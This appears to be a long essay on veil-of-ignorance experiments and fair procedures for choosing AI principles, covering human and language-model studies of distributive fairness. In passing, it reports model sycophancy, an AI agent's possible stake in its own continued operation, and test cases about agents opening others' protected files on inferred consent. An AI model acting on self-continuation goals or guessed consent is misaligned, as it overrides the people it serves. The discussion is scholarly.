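| Location | Groups that set a floor | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
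| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Poland | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

Location and attitudes to redistribution together explained 57% of the variation in the floors. Frohlich and Oppenheimer do not think this undermines their result. In their view, people choose the principle by impartial reasoning, but set the level of the floor by bargaining with others whose preferences differ.

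That separation is too convenient, because the level of the floor decides who benefits and how much everyone else pays. A person with an income of $15,000 would get help under a typical Polish floor and none under a typical North American one. The Polish and North American students agreed that there should be a minimum, but their politics again influenced their choices when they had to decide how high to set it.

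Other experiments are harder to compare because they measured different things. In *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) asked people to choose between hypothetical societies. On average, participants were fairly averse to inequality and also cared a good deal about how their income compared with other people's. Rawls's parties feel no envy and would ignore that comparison, so even on income, his description of them leaves out something real choosers care about.

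Carlsson, Gupta and Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance in India*, measured students' aversion to inequality as a coefficient of relative risk aversion. The coefficient is 0 for someone who cares only about average income and 1 for the logarithmic chooser in the tree example. The students' median was about 3. On the usual formula, someone with a coefficient of 3 is indifferent between a society where half the people get 50 and half get 150, and one where everyone gets 67. For the logarithmic chooser, the equal income would have to be about 87. The students' answers did not depend on their caste.

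In Japan, Ogami, Taniguchi and Shibutani (2018) hid participants' identity, talents and wealth but told them how incomes were distributed. The participants preferred a society where the lowest income was higher to one where the average was higher. D. Bond and J. C. Park also tested Rawls's theory, in Korea and the United States, using groups that had to decide unanimously. Teng, Wang and Yang, a Taiwanese team, include this test in a review in *Justice, What Money Can Buy* and conclude that experiments with a veil have on the whole given the difference principle little support.

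Teng and colleagues suspected that the kind of good being divided mattered more than the country. Rawls applies his principle to primary goods, but most experiments offer small sums of money. The team therefore designed the experiment so that participants needed part of the money to do well later. Participants first divided money between two roles, much as in Hörisch's veil condition. The most efficient division gave 240 units to one person and nothing to the other, while the equal division gave each 80.

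Afterwards, each person had two minutes to move sliders on a screen to their exact midpoints, earning 30 units for each one they centered. A numerical scale made this much easier. In the main version, only people who had received at least 75 units in the division got the scale.

Suppose a participant can position *w* sliders correctly with the scale and *v* without it. Her expected earnings are

½(240 + 30*w*) + ½(0 + 30*v*) = 120 + 15*w* + 15*v*

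under the unequal division, and 80 + 30*w* under the equal one. The equal division is better for her if 15(*w* − *v*) is more than 40, which means that the scale helps her complete at least three more sliders.

A clear majority chose the equal division. When the researchers made losing the scale less serious, more than a third still followed the difference principle. This supports Rawls's view that people protect the worst position when falling into it would deprive them of something essential. It is weaker evidence of concern for others, because many participants could expect to earn more from the equal division. *Comparison of Frames for Choosing a Social Welfare Function* reports a US experiment with consumer items in which a veil did not raise support for maximin above the level among impartial spectators. This also fits the idea that the kind of good being divided matters.

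Across these countries, many people behind a veil give up some average income to protect the poorest. They differ over how much to give up, and maximin is often unpopular when they can choose an income floor instead. The participants are also less varied than the list of countries suggests, because the Polish, North American and Indian experiments all used students.

Stable choices about income do not show that people would agree about faith, land or family. Income is easy to divide, and nearly everyone has some use for more of it. Caste made no difference to how Indian students traded average income against equality, but it might matter a great deal in choosing rules about marriage or temple entry. Herders and farmers could agree on a minimum income and still disagree about whether anyone may fence a pasture.

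### Ethics that starts from relationships

A larger sample would not satisfy critics who object to how the question treats people. Relational ethics holds that people's duties, and often their identities, come from their relationships. If so, a chooser without relationships is not a neutral starting point, because imagining one assumes that people can be understood apart from one another. This view resembles Sandel's theory of the self, but the versions now influential in AI research draw mainly on feminist and African philosophy.

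The computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, presents ubuntu as the African ideal that a person's identity is rooted in connections with others. In ubuntu, right actions connect people, and people pursue their own good by pursuing the common good. She quotes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who contrasts this with the Kantian account of dignity, in which people have a special worth because they can govern themselves. Metz instead bases that worth on their "capacity to relate to others in a communal way".

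In the harvesting game, a chooser compares what each player ends up with. On this relational account, she would also ask whether the AI's help leaves the players better able to help one another. An assistant that brought in the congregation's harvest before its members arrived would do badly by that standard, however many trees it collected.

Dignum wants AI researchers to stop modelling intelligence only as an individual's pursuit of the best result, and to consider how systems change the people and institutions around them. She also suggests extending a rule from clinical ethics to AI. Under this rule, breaching an ethical principle is justifiable if doing so is more likely than not to enhance communal relationships.

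In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) apply ubuntu to trust in AI. They argue that official frameworks treat trustworthiness as a property that an engineer can build into a system and an auditor can certify. In their view, people trust the institutions and professionals behind a system, so developers should build long-term relationships with the communities that will use it. They propose the four principles of communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and publicity about design, and illustrate them with cases from healthcare and education.

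Amugongo and colleagues draw on work by Cornelius Ewuoso when they discuss medical AI. When nobody can explain a system's recommendation, the doctor and patient cannot discuss it properly, it is unclear who is responsible, and the patient cannot make an informed decision. A technical explanation may not be enough if the decision also involves the patient's religion or her role in her family. Amugongo and colleagues therefore want developers to record whom they consulted and how they built those people's values into the system. Researchers running a veil-of-ignorance experiment could keep the same kind of record when they compile their list of options.

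They also prefer "respect for persons" to "respect for autonomy", because it covers people with a reduced capacity to reason as well as those who can decide for themselves. It therefore includes, from the start, the severely disabled people whom Rawls's theory sets aside.

Relational ethics also has a problem with representation. Amugongo and colleagues contrast communal African societies with individualistic Western ones, but this generalisation poorly describes some people in both places. A Namibian who has broken with her family's church may not recognise herself in a statement of her community's values. Developers who consult only the elders replace one supposedly normal standpoint with another.

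The rule about enhancing relationships could also be dangerous. Suppose a woman tells a clinic's AI assistant that her husband hits her and asks it to keep this private. Someone might argue that breaking her confidence is justified because telling the husband's relatives would help reconcile the couple. Metz's version of ubuntu gives a strong reason to refuse, because he regards human rights violations as grave disrespect for people's capacity for communal relationship. Arranging a reconciliation that the woman cannot safely reject would show her little solidarity. Whether the rule is safe therefore depends largely on whether it requires relationships to be just or only peaceful.

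### What returns with identity

Liberals can grant much of this and still defend the veil. People who know their identities when they choose principles bring their power and prejudices to the choice, as well as their knowledge and loyalties. Orchestras adopted screens because judges who could see the musicians were less fair to women. In the experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, even an arbitrary starting position produced some loyalty among spectators with nothing to gain. Attachment to a real faith or nation is likely to have a stronger effect.

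Young's answer to part of this worry was to guarantee oppressed groups representation in public decisions, because open discussion among people with unequal power tends to favour the powerful. That would help against a dominant majority, but someone would have to decide which groups count as oppressed and who may speak for them, and these decisions are also open to prejudice and pressure.

The most useful distinction is between a chooser's own identity and the identities of the people her choice will affect. Hertwig and colleagues discuss predictions of whether defendants will reoffend before trial. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, ages and substance use, so an assessment that ignores gender overestimates the risk women pose. Including gender would allow courts to detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety. Those choosing the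 rule need to know this about women, but their own gender should not affect their choice.

A veil can respect that distinction by giving choosers detailed knowledge of every affected group without telling them which position they will occupy. This works well for a role that an organiser has yet to assign, but less well for a faith or an upbringing, which people cannot set aside. A Catholic choosing principles for a hospital's AI system will still know that she is Catholic, so she should choose alongside people who do not share her faith and can tell her when she has mistaken her own assumptions for everyone's.

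## Language models as choosers without a life of their own

A language model, a program that produces text after training on huge amounts of human writing, has no faith, family, class or country to set aside when it chooses principles. It can write as a Catholic in one conversation and as an atheist in the next. It fits Sandel's description of the unencumbered self, which can take up any attachment and drop it again, better than any human being does. Experiments with models can therefore suggest what guides a choice when the chooser has no life of its own.

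### The view from everywhere

Rawls makes his parties impartial by taking their identities away. In *Justice After Identity*, the media scholar W. Russell Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might be impartial by drawing on many identities at once, since its training text includes writing by and about people of many classes, nations and religions. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere". If models offered such a view, communitarians could no longer object that the procedure removes the sources of people's values.

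Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and gives four possible explanations for answers that look impartial. A model might reason as Rawls recommends, protecting basic liberties and the worst-off and giving the same answer whatever identity a researcher assigns to it. It might produce a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text. It might repeat the norms of the educated, English-speaking professionals who write much of that text. Or, later in training, its developers might have rewarded answers that sound fair, inclusive and harmless.

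Suppose a city asks a model whether to spend its clinic budget on the poorest district. The answer could be yes, in much the same words, under any of these explanations. Someone who disagrees has good reason to care which explanation is true, because a software company's idea of what sounds fair has no special authority over her.

The statistical compromise is the most literal version of a view from everywhere, but it would not give everyone equal weight. Neuman points out that affluent and well-connected people write and preserve more documents, and that marginalised groups may appear mainly in descriptions by outsiders. Developers could add more text from neglected groups, but they would then have to decide how much weight each group deserves, which is itself a question about justice.

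Neuman proposes several ways to tell the explanations apart. Researchers could compare a model's answers when they assign it no identity, when they tell it it is rich or poor, and when they tell it it doesn't know which it will be. They could also describe a society of invented groups, such as "Orins" and "Belans", and then give the groups familiar names without changing anyone's income or health. If the answer changes, the model is responding to the names. Comparing a model's answers before and after its later training would show how much of its apparent fairness came from that training.

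Even a model that passed these tests would differ from a person behind a veil. Rawls's parties are cautious because they choose for people who will have to live with the result. A model told that it may "turn out to be poor" will not experience poverty, so it can at best predict what someone who had to live with the result would choose. Neuman adds that this detachment may not last, because an AI agent with long-term goals inside an organisation could have objectives that depend on its own continued operation. A fair procedure might then have to hide whether the chooser is human or artificial.

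### Rerunning an experiment with AI agents

Luca Deck and colleagues compared models directly with people in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*. They reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's income-distribution experiment with AI agents in place of the students.

The researchers told each agent to behave like a college student and gave it a name, a limited memory and a bank balance in place of real payment. The agents took turns speaking for up to ten rounds and had to reach a unanimous decision by secret ballot. In the main comparison, all the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers then tried three Chinese models and three other American ones. In a separate test, they had Gemini agents work in English, Mandarin or Spanish.

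| Groups | Total | Floor principle | Maximin | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34 | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini agents, main comparison | 33 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 33 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Other American models | 33 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini agents in English | 34 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini agents in Mandarin | 34 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini agents in Spanish | 34 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

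In the main comparison, 88% of the Gemini groups chose the floor principle, against 68% of the student groups. 9.1% of the Gemini groups failed to agree, against 20.6% of the student groups. Fisher's exact test gives *P* values of about 0.08 and 0.30 for these differences, so the counts alone are weak evidence that agents agree more readily than people. The individual rankings are better evidence, because Deck and colleagues found that the agents' own rankings moved towards the group's choice during discussion much more than the students' did.

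Agreement among such agents also means less than agreement among students. Sandel objected that Rawls's parties are so alike that the original position in effect contains only one person. Five agents that run on one company's models, all instructed to act like students, are nearly as alike, so their unanimity does not show that people who differ from one another could live with the principle.

Changing the models changed the result considerably. Groups running on Chinese models split almost evenly between maximin and the floor principle, whereas only 4 of the 33 groups running on the other American models chose maximin (*P* ≈ 0.01). This does not establish a difference between countries, because three models from each is a tiny sample, the models differ in size and purpose, and one unusual model could account for many of the 14 maximin groups. But a public body that consulted AI agents behind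 a veil might well get a different principle if it changed its supplier.

The agents that worked in Spanish are an exception to the pattern of easy agreement. Of their 34 groups, 15 failed to agree, compared with 4 in English (*P* ≈ 0.006). The Spanish failure rate was also about twice the students'. Among the groups that agreed, 17 of 19 in Spanish and all 30 in English chose the floor principle, so language affected whether the agents agreed much more than which principle they chose. The Spanish-language agents started with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety. Some of their groups might also have agreed with more time, since the agents had to stop after ten rounds while the students could talk for as long as they liked.

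The agents may have recognised the experiment, since accounts of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results have been in print for decades. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that recent models often refer to published findings in their written reasoning when a task resembles a well-known economic game. If the Gemini agents did the same, their preference for a floor partly repeats the students' choice and is not independent support for it.

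### How the model and the question change the answer

In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues had four openly available models choose a society without being told whether they would have its high or low income.

| Society | High income | Low income | Who would choose it, given equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | Someone who wants the highest expected income |
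| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | Someone with logarithmic utility |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | Someone more cautious than that |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | A maximin chooser |

All four models avoided society A. Microsoft's Phi-4 consistently chose full equality, while Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 tended to choose B or C, which have moderate inequality. None of these models has a social class or a family, so the differences in their choices presumably come from how their developers built and trained them.

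The same model can also appear to hold different principles, depending on how someone asks. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods fairly among other people and compared their answers with those of human participants in an earlier study. In one example, one person values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. The division with the largest total value gives the first person 80 and the second 40. The division that is best for whoever gets less gives the first person 45 and the second 65. Giving both exactly the same value, 35 each, requires throwing an object away.

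People often preferred divisions that minimised inequality. The models rarely proposed such divisions themselves, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked them from a list of options. Working out an equal division takes more calculation than recognising one, so the models may have failed to find the divisions they would have picked. Whatever the reason, an experiment that offers a list, as the harvesting game did, may not predict how a model will allocate something without one.

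*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) found that three of the same models also favored large totals when told to divide goods fairly. The models achieved 92% to 94% of the largest possible total but often left some people envying others' shares. A standard algorithm achieved 86% and did far better at avoiding envy.

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried to place models on a scale that runs from utilitarianism to maximin. Let sᵢ be the loss that group *i* suffers and wᵢ the weight it receives, with weights that add up to 1. The chooser tries to minimise

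(Σᵢ wᵢ·sᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

When *p* is 1, this is the average loss. The largest loss counts for more as *p* grows, and only the largest loss counts when *p* is infinite. Suppose two groups have equal weight, and one plan for disaster relief leaves them with losses of 2 and 10 while another leaves each with 7. The unequal plan is better when *p* is 1, because its average loss is 6 rather than 7, but the equal plan is slightly better when *p* is 2, with a result of 7 compared with about 7.2.

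Each answer to such a choice narrows the possible range of *p*. A chooser with a settled principle should arrive at the same *p* wherever the questions start. In a disaster relief scenario, four models appeared roughly utilitarian when the questions started at *p* = 1 and more egalitarian when they started at infinity. Becquey and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Whatever the cause, whoever writes the opening question can push the answer towards Harsanyi or Rawls.

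Describing the task differently has a similar effect. Most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested split a sum of money almost evenly with another party who had no say, and the researchers estimate that the models were more averse to inequality than people usually are. When the researchers presented the decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves.

A generous offer does not always reflect concern for the other party. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) used the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. The models' seemingly altruistic offers reflected the risk of rejection. As with people, it is therefore unclear whether a model's choices behind a veil reflect fairness or insurance against a bad outcome.

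### One answer where people have several

In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), language models judged the same divisions of treasure among four pirates as 150 people had in an earlier study. Each participant or model took the place of one pirate, without a veil of ignorance, and either said whether that pirate's share was acceptable or decided whether to swap it for another pirate's.

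The models' answers matched those of individual people only 55% to 67% of the time. They matched best when a share was very large or very small, and people also agreed most with one another in those cases. When a share met only a relaxed standard of fairness, people accepted it about half the time. Most models accepted such shares much less often, and the advanced reasoning models almost never did. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched people less closely than the much smaller Phi-4.

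Some people also swapped their share for a worse one so that another pirate would gain. Most models never did this. They usually acted to increase the payoff given in the instructions, even though they have no use for treasure and would have lost nothing by being generous. Rawls's mutually disinterested parties behave in much the same way, but they may be acting for someone devoted to a child or a church, whereas a model does not represent any such person.

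Han and colleagues conclude that one model cannot represent a distribution of views. When they trained two models further on the human answers, Phi-4 improved mainly by copying the most common answer, and Gemma 3 got much worse on some questions. The human data came mostly from the United States and Canada, so they cover only some of the views a model would have to represent.

Models from different companies can give uniform answers too. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), six of the eight models refused to push someone off the footbridge to save five people, one declined to answer, and only Gemini endorsed pushing. Most people also refuse, so the models may reflect a large human majority. But the minority who would push, or who would refuse for religious reasons, might not find their views in the models' answers. People who wrote little of the training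 text could be left out again if an organisation used the models in place of a public consultation.

### Hiding identity from people and from models

In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) tested how hiding identity affects group decisions. They put 748 people into groups of four, each with two men. Each group discussed a survival exercise and elected a leader, whose performance determined the group's reward. In 88 groups, members could see one another's names, pronouns and chosen avatars. In the other 99, they saw only animal names such as "Bear".

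Men did not perform significantly better than the others, but they won 65% of the elections in the groups with visible identities and 55% in the groups with animal names. That 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better that groups with hidden identities were less likely to pass over their strongest candidate. But even with identities hidden, some strong candidates still did not put themselves forward. People with animal names still knew their own gender and still had whatever confidence they had learned.

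The researchers then gave model agents the human participants' profiles and had them read the human groups' discussions before voting. When identities were visible, Gemini agents elected the same leader as the people did in 46% of groups, compared with 25% by chance, and reproduced much of the people's bias. Claude agents chose leaders who scored 2% below the best member of their group, while people chose leaders who scored 14.5% below.

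Claude's result is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly any agent will make a good leader if they all perform almost identically. In 93% of Claude's groups with visible identities, at least one man and one other member tied for the top score, compared with 36% of the human groups.

When the researchers hid the names but let each agent keep its own profile, the Claude groups elected men 73% of the time, up from 57%. When the researchers also removed the agents' profiles, the figure fell to 52%. Both models were small and publicly available in April 2025, and the researchers used a single set of instructions, so other models may behave differently. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that hiding more about people always makes a choice fairer.

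These findings partly support the communitarians. A model can lack every personal attachment and still have a standpoint, which depends on its training text, its developer and the language it works in. But Rawls's parties are only part of a thought experiment, so a model's biases do not show that the original position picks out the wrong reasons. The biases are a stronger objection to letting a model choose the principles.

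### Helping people imagine other lives

A model may be more useful for helping human choosers than for replacing them. Okin wanted people behind the veil to think from each position in turn, but few people know enough about other lives to do this well. Someone choosing rules for divorce could ask a model how each rule might affect people whose lives she knows little about.

*A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) takes a similar view, that AI's role in subjective decisions is to raise perspectives the user has not considered. A model can do this without answering as most people would. An unusual answer may even help more, provided the user treats it as something to think about, not as a verdict.

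AI has already been used to help people consider other perspectives. *A Day in Their Shoes* (2025) uses interactive fiction written with a language model to help readers take the perspective of workers in stigmatised jobs. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) cites a study by Tessler and colleagues in which AI-facilitated discussions helped participants engage with dissenting views and improved group consensus. Those participants kept their own views and could answer back, whereas the agents in Deck's experiment could do so only on behalf of invented students.

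A model may describe other people convincingly but wrongly. Neuman distinguishes between copying a group's vocabulary, matching its average opinions, and reproducing how its members weigh conflicting concerns and disagree among themselves. Only a model that did the last would seriously simulate how people in that group reason. To test for this, Neuman suggests comparing the answers of people who do not fit a single stereotype, such as poor conservatives or religious progressives, with those of models assigned the same identities.

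Even an accurate simulation of people's views would not entitle a government to decide without consulting them. Neuman calls skipping that consultation "technocratic ventriloquism", because people have political standing as well as opinions. In the harvesting example, a model could help the congregation understand why the family will not sell the trees over its grandparents' graves. The family should still be able to read that account, correct it and add what the model left out.

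## Procedures that keep identity in view

The family in the harvesting example can correct a mistaken account of its grandparents' graves only if it helps choose the AI's principles. But if the family takes part knowing who it is, so will everyone else, and people who know what they own and believe can push for principles that suit them. Several proposals are meant to use this knowledge without letting self-interest decide the outcome. Some reveal facts gradually or ask people for reasons that others could accept. Others simulate a negotiation, or collect the public's views and derive principles from them.

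### Lifting the veil in steps

Rawls intended the full veil for only some decisions. In his four-stage sequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* entry describes, the parties learn more about their society as their decisions become more specific. The last column below is only one way to extend this idea to AI, which Rawls was not writing about.

| Stage | What the parties know | What they decide | Possible counterpart for AI |
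|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | General facts | Principles of justice | Principles for all AI systems |
| Constitution | Also their society's political culture and economic development | A constitution that realises the principles | A developer's rules for a model |
| Legislation | Also further details of the society | Specific laws | Settings for a hospital, school or valley |
| Cases | Everything | How the laws apply to a case | The response to one request |

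In the encyclopedia's example, the parties turn freedom of thought into a right to free political speech, and then into narrower rights, such as the right to criticise the government. A principle for AI could develop in the same way. People might first agree that AI should respect what others hold sacred, then that it may not disturb a burial place without the family's consent, and later that in this valley the trees over a grave count as part of the burial place.

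Someone deciding at the legislative stage could know that the valley contains a burial ground and a congregation without knowing whether she belongs to either. She could consider the rule from each position in turn, as Okin recommended, with far more information than a full veil allows. The general rule would also restrain neighbours who know who they are. If the valley's residents voted on a path across the burial ground, the congregation's 30 members would outvote the family's four, but the AI would still need the family's consent to clear it.

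However, the sequence limits the reasons people may give. According to *The four-stage sequence* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, the parties must at every stage rely on premises that all citizens could reasonably endorse. The family could say that people care deeply about where their dead lie, but not that cutting the trees would harm the dead, even if that is its main reason. This limit can affect the result, because legislators who consider only the family's grief might think that money could make up for moving the graves.

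Rawls's parties are also imaginary, while real residents know from the start which field is theirs. An organisation could approximate the sequence by giving the stages to different people. One panel might write general rules without knowing where they will apply, residents might propose local settings, and an outsider might settle disputes. This would be slow, and the outsider might misunderstand the valley.

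Mistakes in the early stages also carry into later ones. If the general principles mention only help for the disadvantaged, residents may have no authority to protect a grave. But a developer, unlike Rawls's parties, can revise the principles later, so an AI version of the sequence should allow for changing them in response to local cases.

### Principles that people can justify to each other

*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes. The paper rejects two common alternatives, aligning AI with human intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless, because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several people. For example, telling a hospital's AI to help does not settle what it should do when a patient and his daughter want different things. The paper also objects that neither approach takes seriously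 the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about value.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) had already suggested that principles should come from fair social deliberation and that people should actively endorse them. It allowed the principles to vary with local customs and the practice in question.

In the burial-ground dispute, the congregation would have to justify the path with a reason that the family could accept even while losing something. Having more members would not be enough. The two sides might agree that the AI should leave the graves alone and clear a longer path around them, because each can see why the other cares.

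This is more a standard for judging procedures than a procedure. Either a veil of ignorance or a public assembly might meet it. People can disagree about which process is fair. The family might want one vote per household and the congregation one per person, and they could also dispute any process for settling that question. Confident speakers may also have an advantage when everyone has to argue their case.

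AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The talk also argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. If two patients need the same bed and one has a claim three times as strong, a lottery could give that patient a 75% chance and the other 25%, so that the weaker claim still has some weight. But proportional chances suit claims to a scarce good better than they suit a right to refuse. A lottery that gave the AI a 25% chance of clearing the family's graves would not satisfy the family.

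Fair principles can still lead to bad results. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes three sources of misalignment: whose values a system serves, whether its formal objective matches those people's real aim, and whether they have enough information to check what it does. A fair process mainly addresses the first.

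LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the system learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where police have patrolled. The family and the congregation could have a similar problem if they agreed on a fair rule about graves but the AI recognised only graves on an official register. They would then need a way to report the mistake and get it corrected.

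### Estimating what people would agree to

An AI system that handles thousands of requests a day cannot gather everyone affected by each one. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) that the system should estimate what those people would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. The approach builds on contractualism, which bases moral principles on agreements people would make under suitable conditions.

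*Contractualist Moral Cognition* also describes a psychological version of the idea, the theory that human moral thinking approximates negotiation because real negotiation takes too much time and effort for most decisions. For example, a person usually follows a rule against touching a neighbour's property, but may break it to put out a fire because she assumes the neighbour would want her to.

An AI system could likewise follow a stored rule, simulate a negotiation or ask people to negotiate. Levine and colleagues also mention simulating a choice behind a veil of ignorance. They suggest that the ideal arrangement *x* is the one with the largest product of everyone's gains:

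Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x).

Each Δuᵢ(x) is how much better off person *i* would be than without cooperation. Suppose one plan gives the family and the congregation gains of 3 each, and another gives them 1 and 8 respectively. The second plan has the larger total (9 rather than 6), but the first has the larger product (9 rather than 8). A big enough gain for one side can still outweigh a loss of equality. If the second plan's gains were 1 and 10, its product would be 10, more than the first plan's 9.

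The system decides how much effort to spend by subtracting each method's computing cost from its expected benefit. If a stored rule has an expected product of 7 and costs 1, while a simulated negotiation has an expected product of 9 and costs 4, the system chooses the rule, which scores 6 against 5. If the benefits were ten times as large and the costs stayed the same, it would choose the negotiation, which would score 86 against 69. But the formula gives equal weight to the company's computing costs and the family's losses if the cheaper method gets the answer wrong, even though different people bear them.

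Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases that AI agents might face. Following a familiar rule gave the right answer in the easy half, while in the hard half everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. In one case, the models had to judge whether an agent should open a protected file on a shared drive when it could not contact the research collaborator who owned it.

When told to follow rules, the models used little computing and did well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. When they chose the method themselves, they fell between the two in effort and accuracy. Models given no guidance about how to reason were also reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases. The smallest model benefited most from the guidance.

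The researchers wrote the cases themselves and used the contractualist ideal to decide the correct answers, so "accuracy" means agreement with the theory. The experiment does not test whether real collaborators would be happy for an AI agent to open their files.

The same doubt arises with the graves. If a storm left a tree about to fall on them and nobody could reach the family, an AI could reasonably infer that the family would want the tree removed. On an ordinary day, an AI that knows the family is poor might infer that they would accept the money from selling the trees, and be wrong. It should ask the family rather than treat its guess as consent.

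*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) relates this problem to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between reasoning alone and giving reasons to the people affected, who can challenge them. Levine and colleagues' method anticipates people's objections, but Habermas wanted an actual discussion. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that language-model simulations do not yet meet standards of deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

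Even an accurate simulation can favour the powerful. Suppose the family and the congregation could share 10 units of benefit by cooperating, and neither would get anything otherwise. The largest product comes from giving each side 5. Now suppose the congregation could get 6 without the family's cooperation. If *c* is the congregation's share, the product becomes

(c − 6)(10 − c),

which is largest when *c* is 8. The family's share falls from 5 to 2 because the congregation can afford to walk away. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that involve coercion, but the congregation has not threatened anyone. This is the kind of "threat advantage" that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls wanted the veil to remove.

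Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence*, suggest recentring the theory on impartial deliberation. A cautious person who did not know which side she would be on would divide the 10 units equally. But the congregation would then get 5, less than the 6 it could get alone, so it would have no selfish reason to agree. A designer therefore has to decide whether the AI should aim for a deal that benefits everyone or for the terms an impartial person would choose. The impartial version brings back a veil, though the person behind it could still know what the graves mean to the family.

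### Asking people who know who they are

Some developers and researchers have asked the public for principles without using a veil. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues presented in 2024, participants proposed principles for a language model's constitution, the written set of principles that developers train it to follow. They then voted on a subset of the proposals.

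Open proposals let the public help write the list, so the family could suggest a rule about graves. General wording also protects somewhat against self-interest, because someone voting on whether AI should be honest cannot easily tell how the rule will affect her income. But in a vote on the path across the burial ground, the congregation would know its interests and could win by numbers alone.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) presents Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that derives principles from what people write about their reasons and values. The paper argues that a record of which response someone preferred is not enough. In one example, a user says, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and two AI responses ask for clarification. The annotators found one response dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.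 From the preference alone, a reader might assume that the other response won because it was more detailed.

The researchers combined two existing datasets. HelpSteer2 contains people's reasons for preferring one response to another. PRISM includes statements participants wrote, before using the models in that study, about how AI should behave in general. In these statements, participants raised concerns that seldom come up when people compare ordinary responses. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons.

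The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings. For the PRISM statements, it uses a method designed to keep different groups' values represented.
3. A language model summarises the most central principles in each group.
4. Software scores the summaries and keeps the best five from each dataset.

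The resulting constitution included instructions for the AI to avoid false or harmful information, act impartially and be friendly, kind and respectful. Bell and colleagues compared it with one from an older method that infers principles only from people's preferences. They recruited 101 participants through Prolific, and 51 of them compared the two constitutions as a whole.

| Question | Share favouring the new constitution, leaving out ties |
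|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 80% |
| Which would you prefer for governing AI in the United States? | 80% |
| Which has a stronger moral grounding? | 96% |
| Which is more coherent? | 74% |
| Which could a diverse community more reasonably accept? | 71% |

The other 50 participants rated individual principles from both constitutions without being told which constitution each came from. They showed no significant preference for the new principles. The only significant difference was on fairness, where they rated the older method's principles slightly higher. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution by how its principles work together as well as by each principle on its own.

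Another explanation is that people comparing the two lists noticed that the older method's constitution did not mention harm or bias. It was mostly about style, such as using paragraphs and giving detailed answers. The older method also used only the HelpSteer2 preferences, whereas half of the new constitution came from PRISM. The survey therefore supports asking people about their general values, but it does not show how much the written reasons helped.

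The researchers also trained a small model on each constitution and tested both models with 100 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses, compared with 37% for the other model. The two models did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. The choice of principles can evidently change how a model behaves, even if participants rate the principles similarly when judging them one at a time.

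The method would probably not protect the graves, because it instructs the language model to write general principles. A request to spare the trees over a grandparent's grave might become a principle about respecting what matters to people. A thick model of value would keep the connection with the grandparents that generalizing the request removes.

The scoring makes this harder. A principle from HelpSteer2 gets a score equal to the number of preferences it predicts correctly, divided by the number of relevant cases plus 9. A principle about clarity that is right in 90 of 100 relevant cases scores 90/109, or about 0.83. One about burial that is right in all three relevant cases scores 3/12, or 0.25. The researchers wanted to penalise principles that are rarely relevant, but a rare concern may be the most important one in someone's life.

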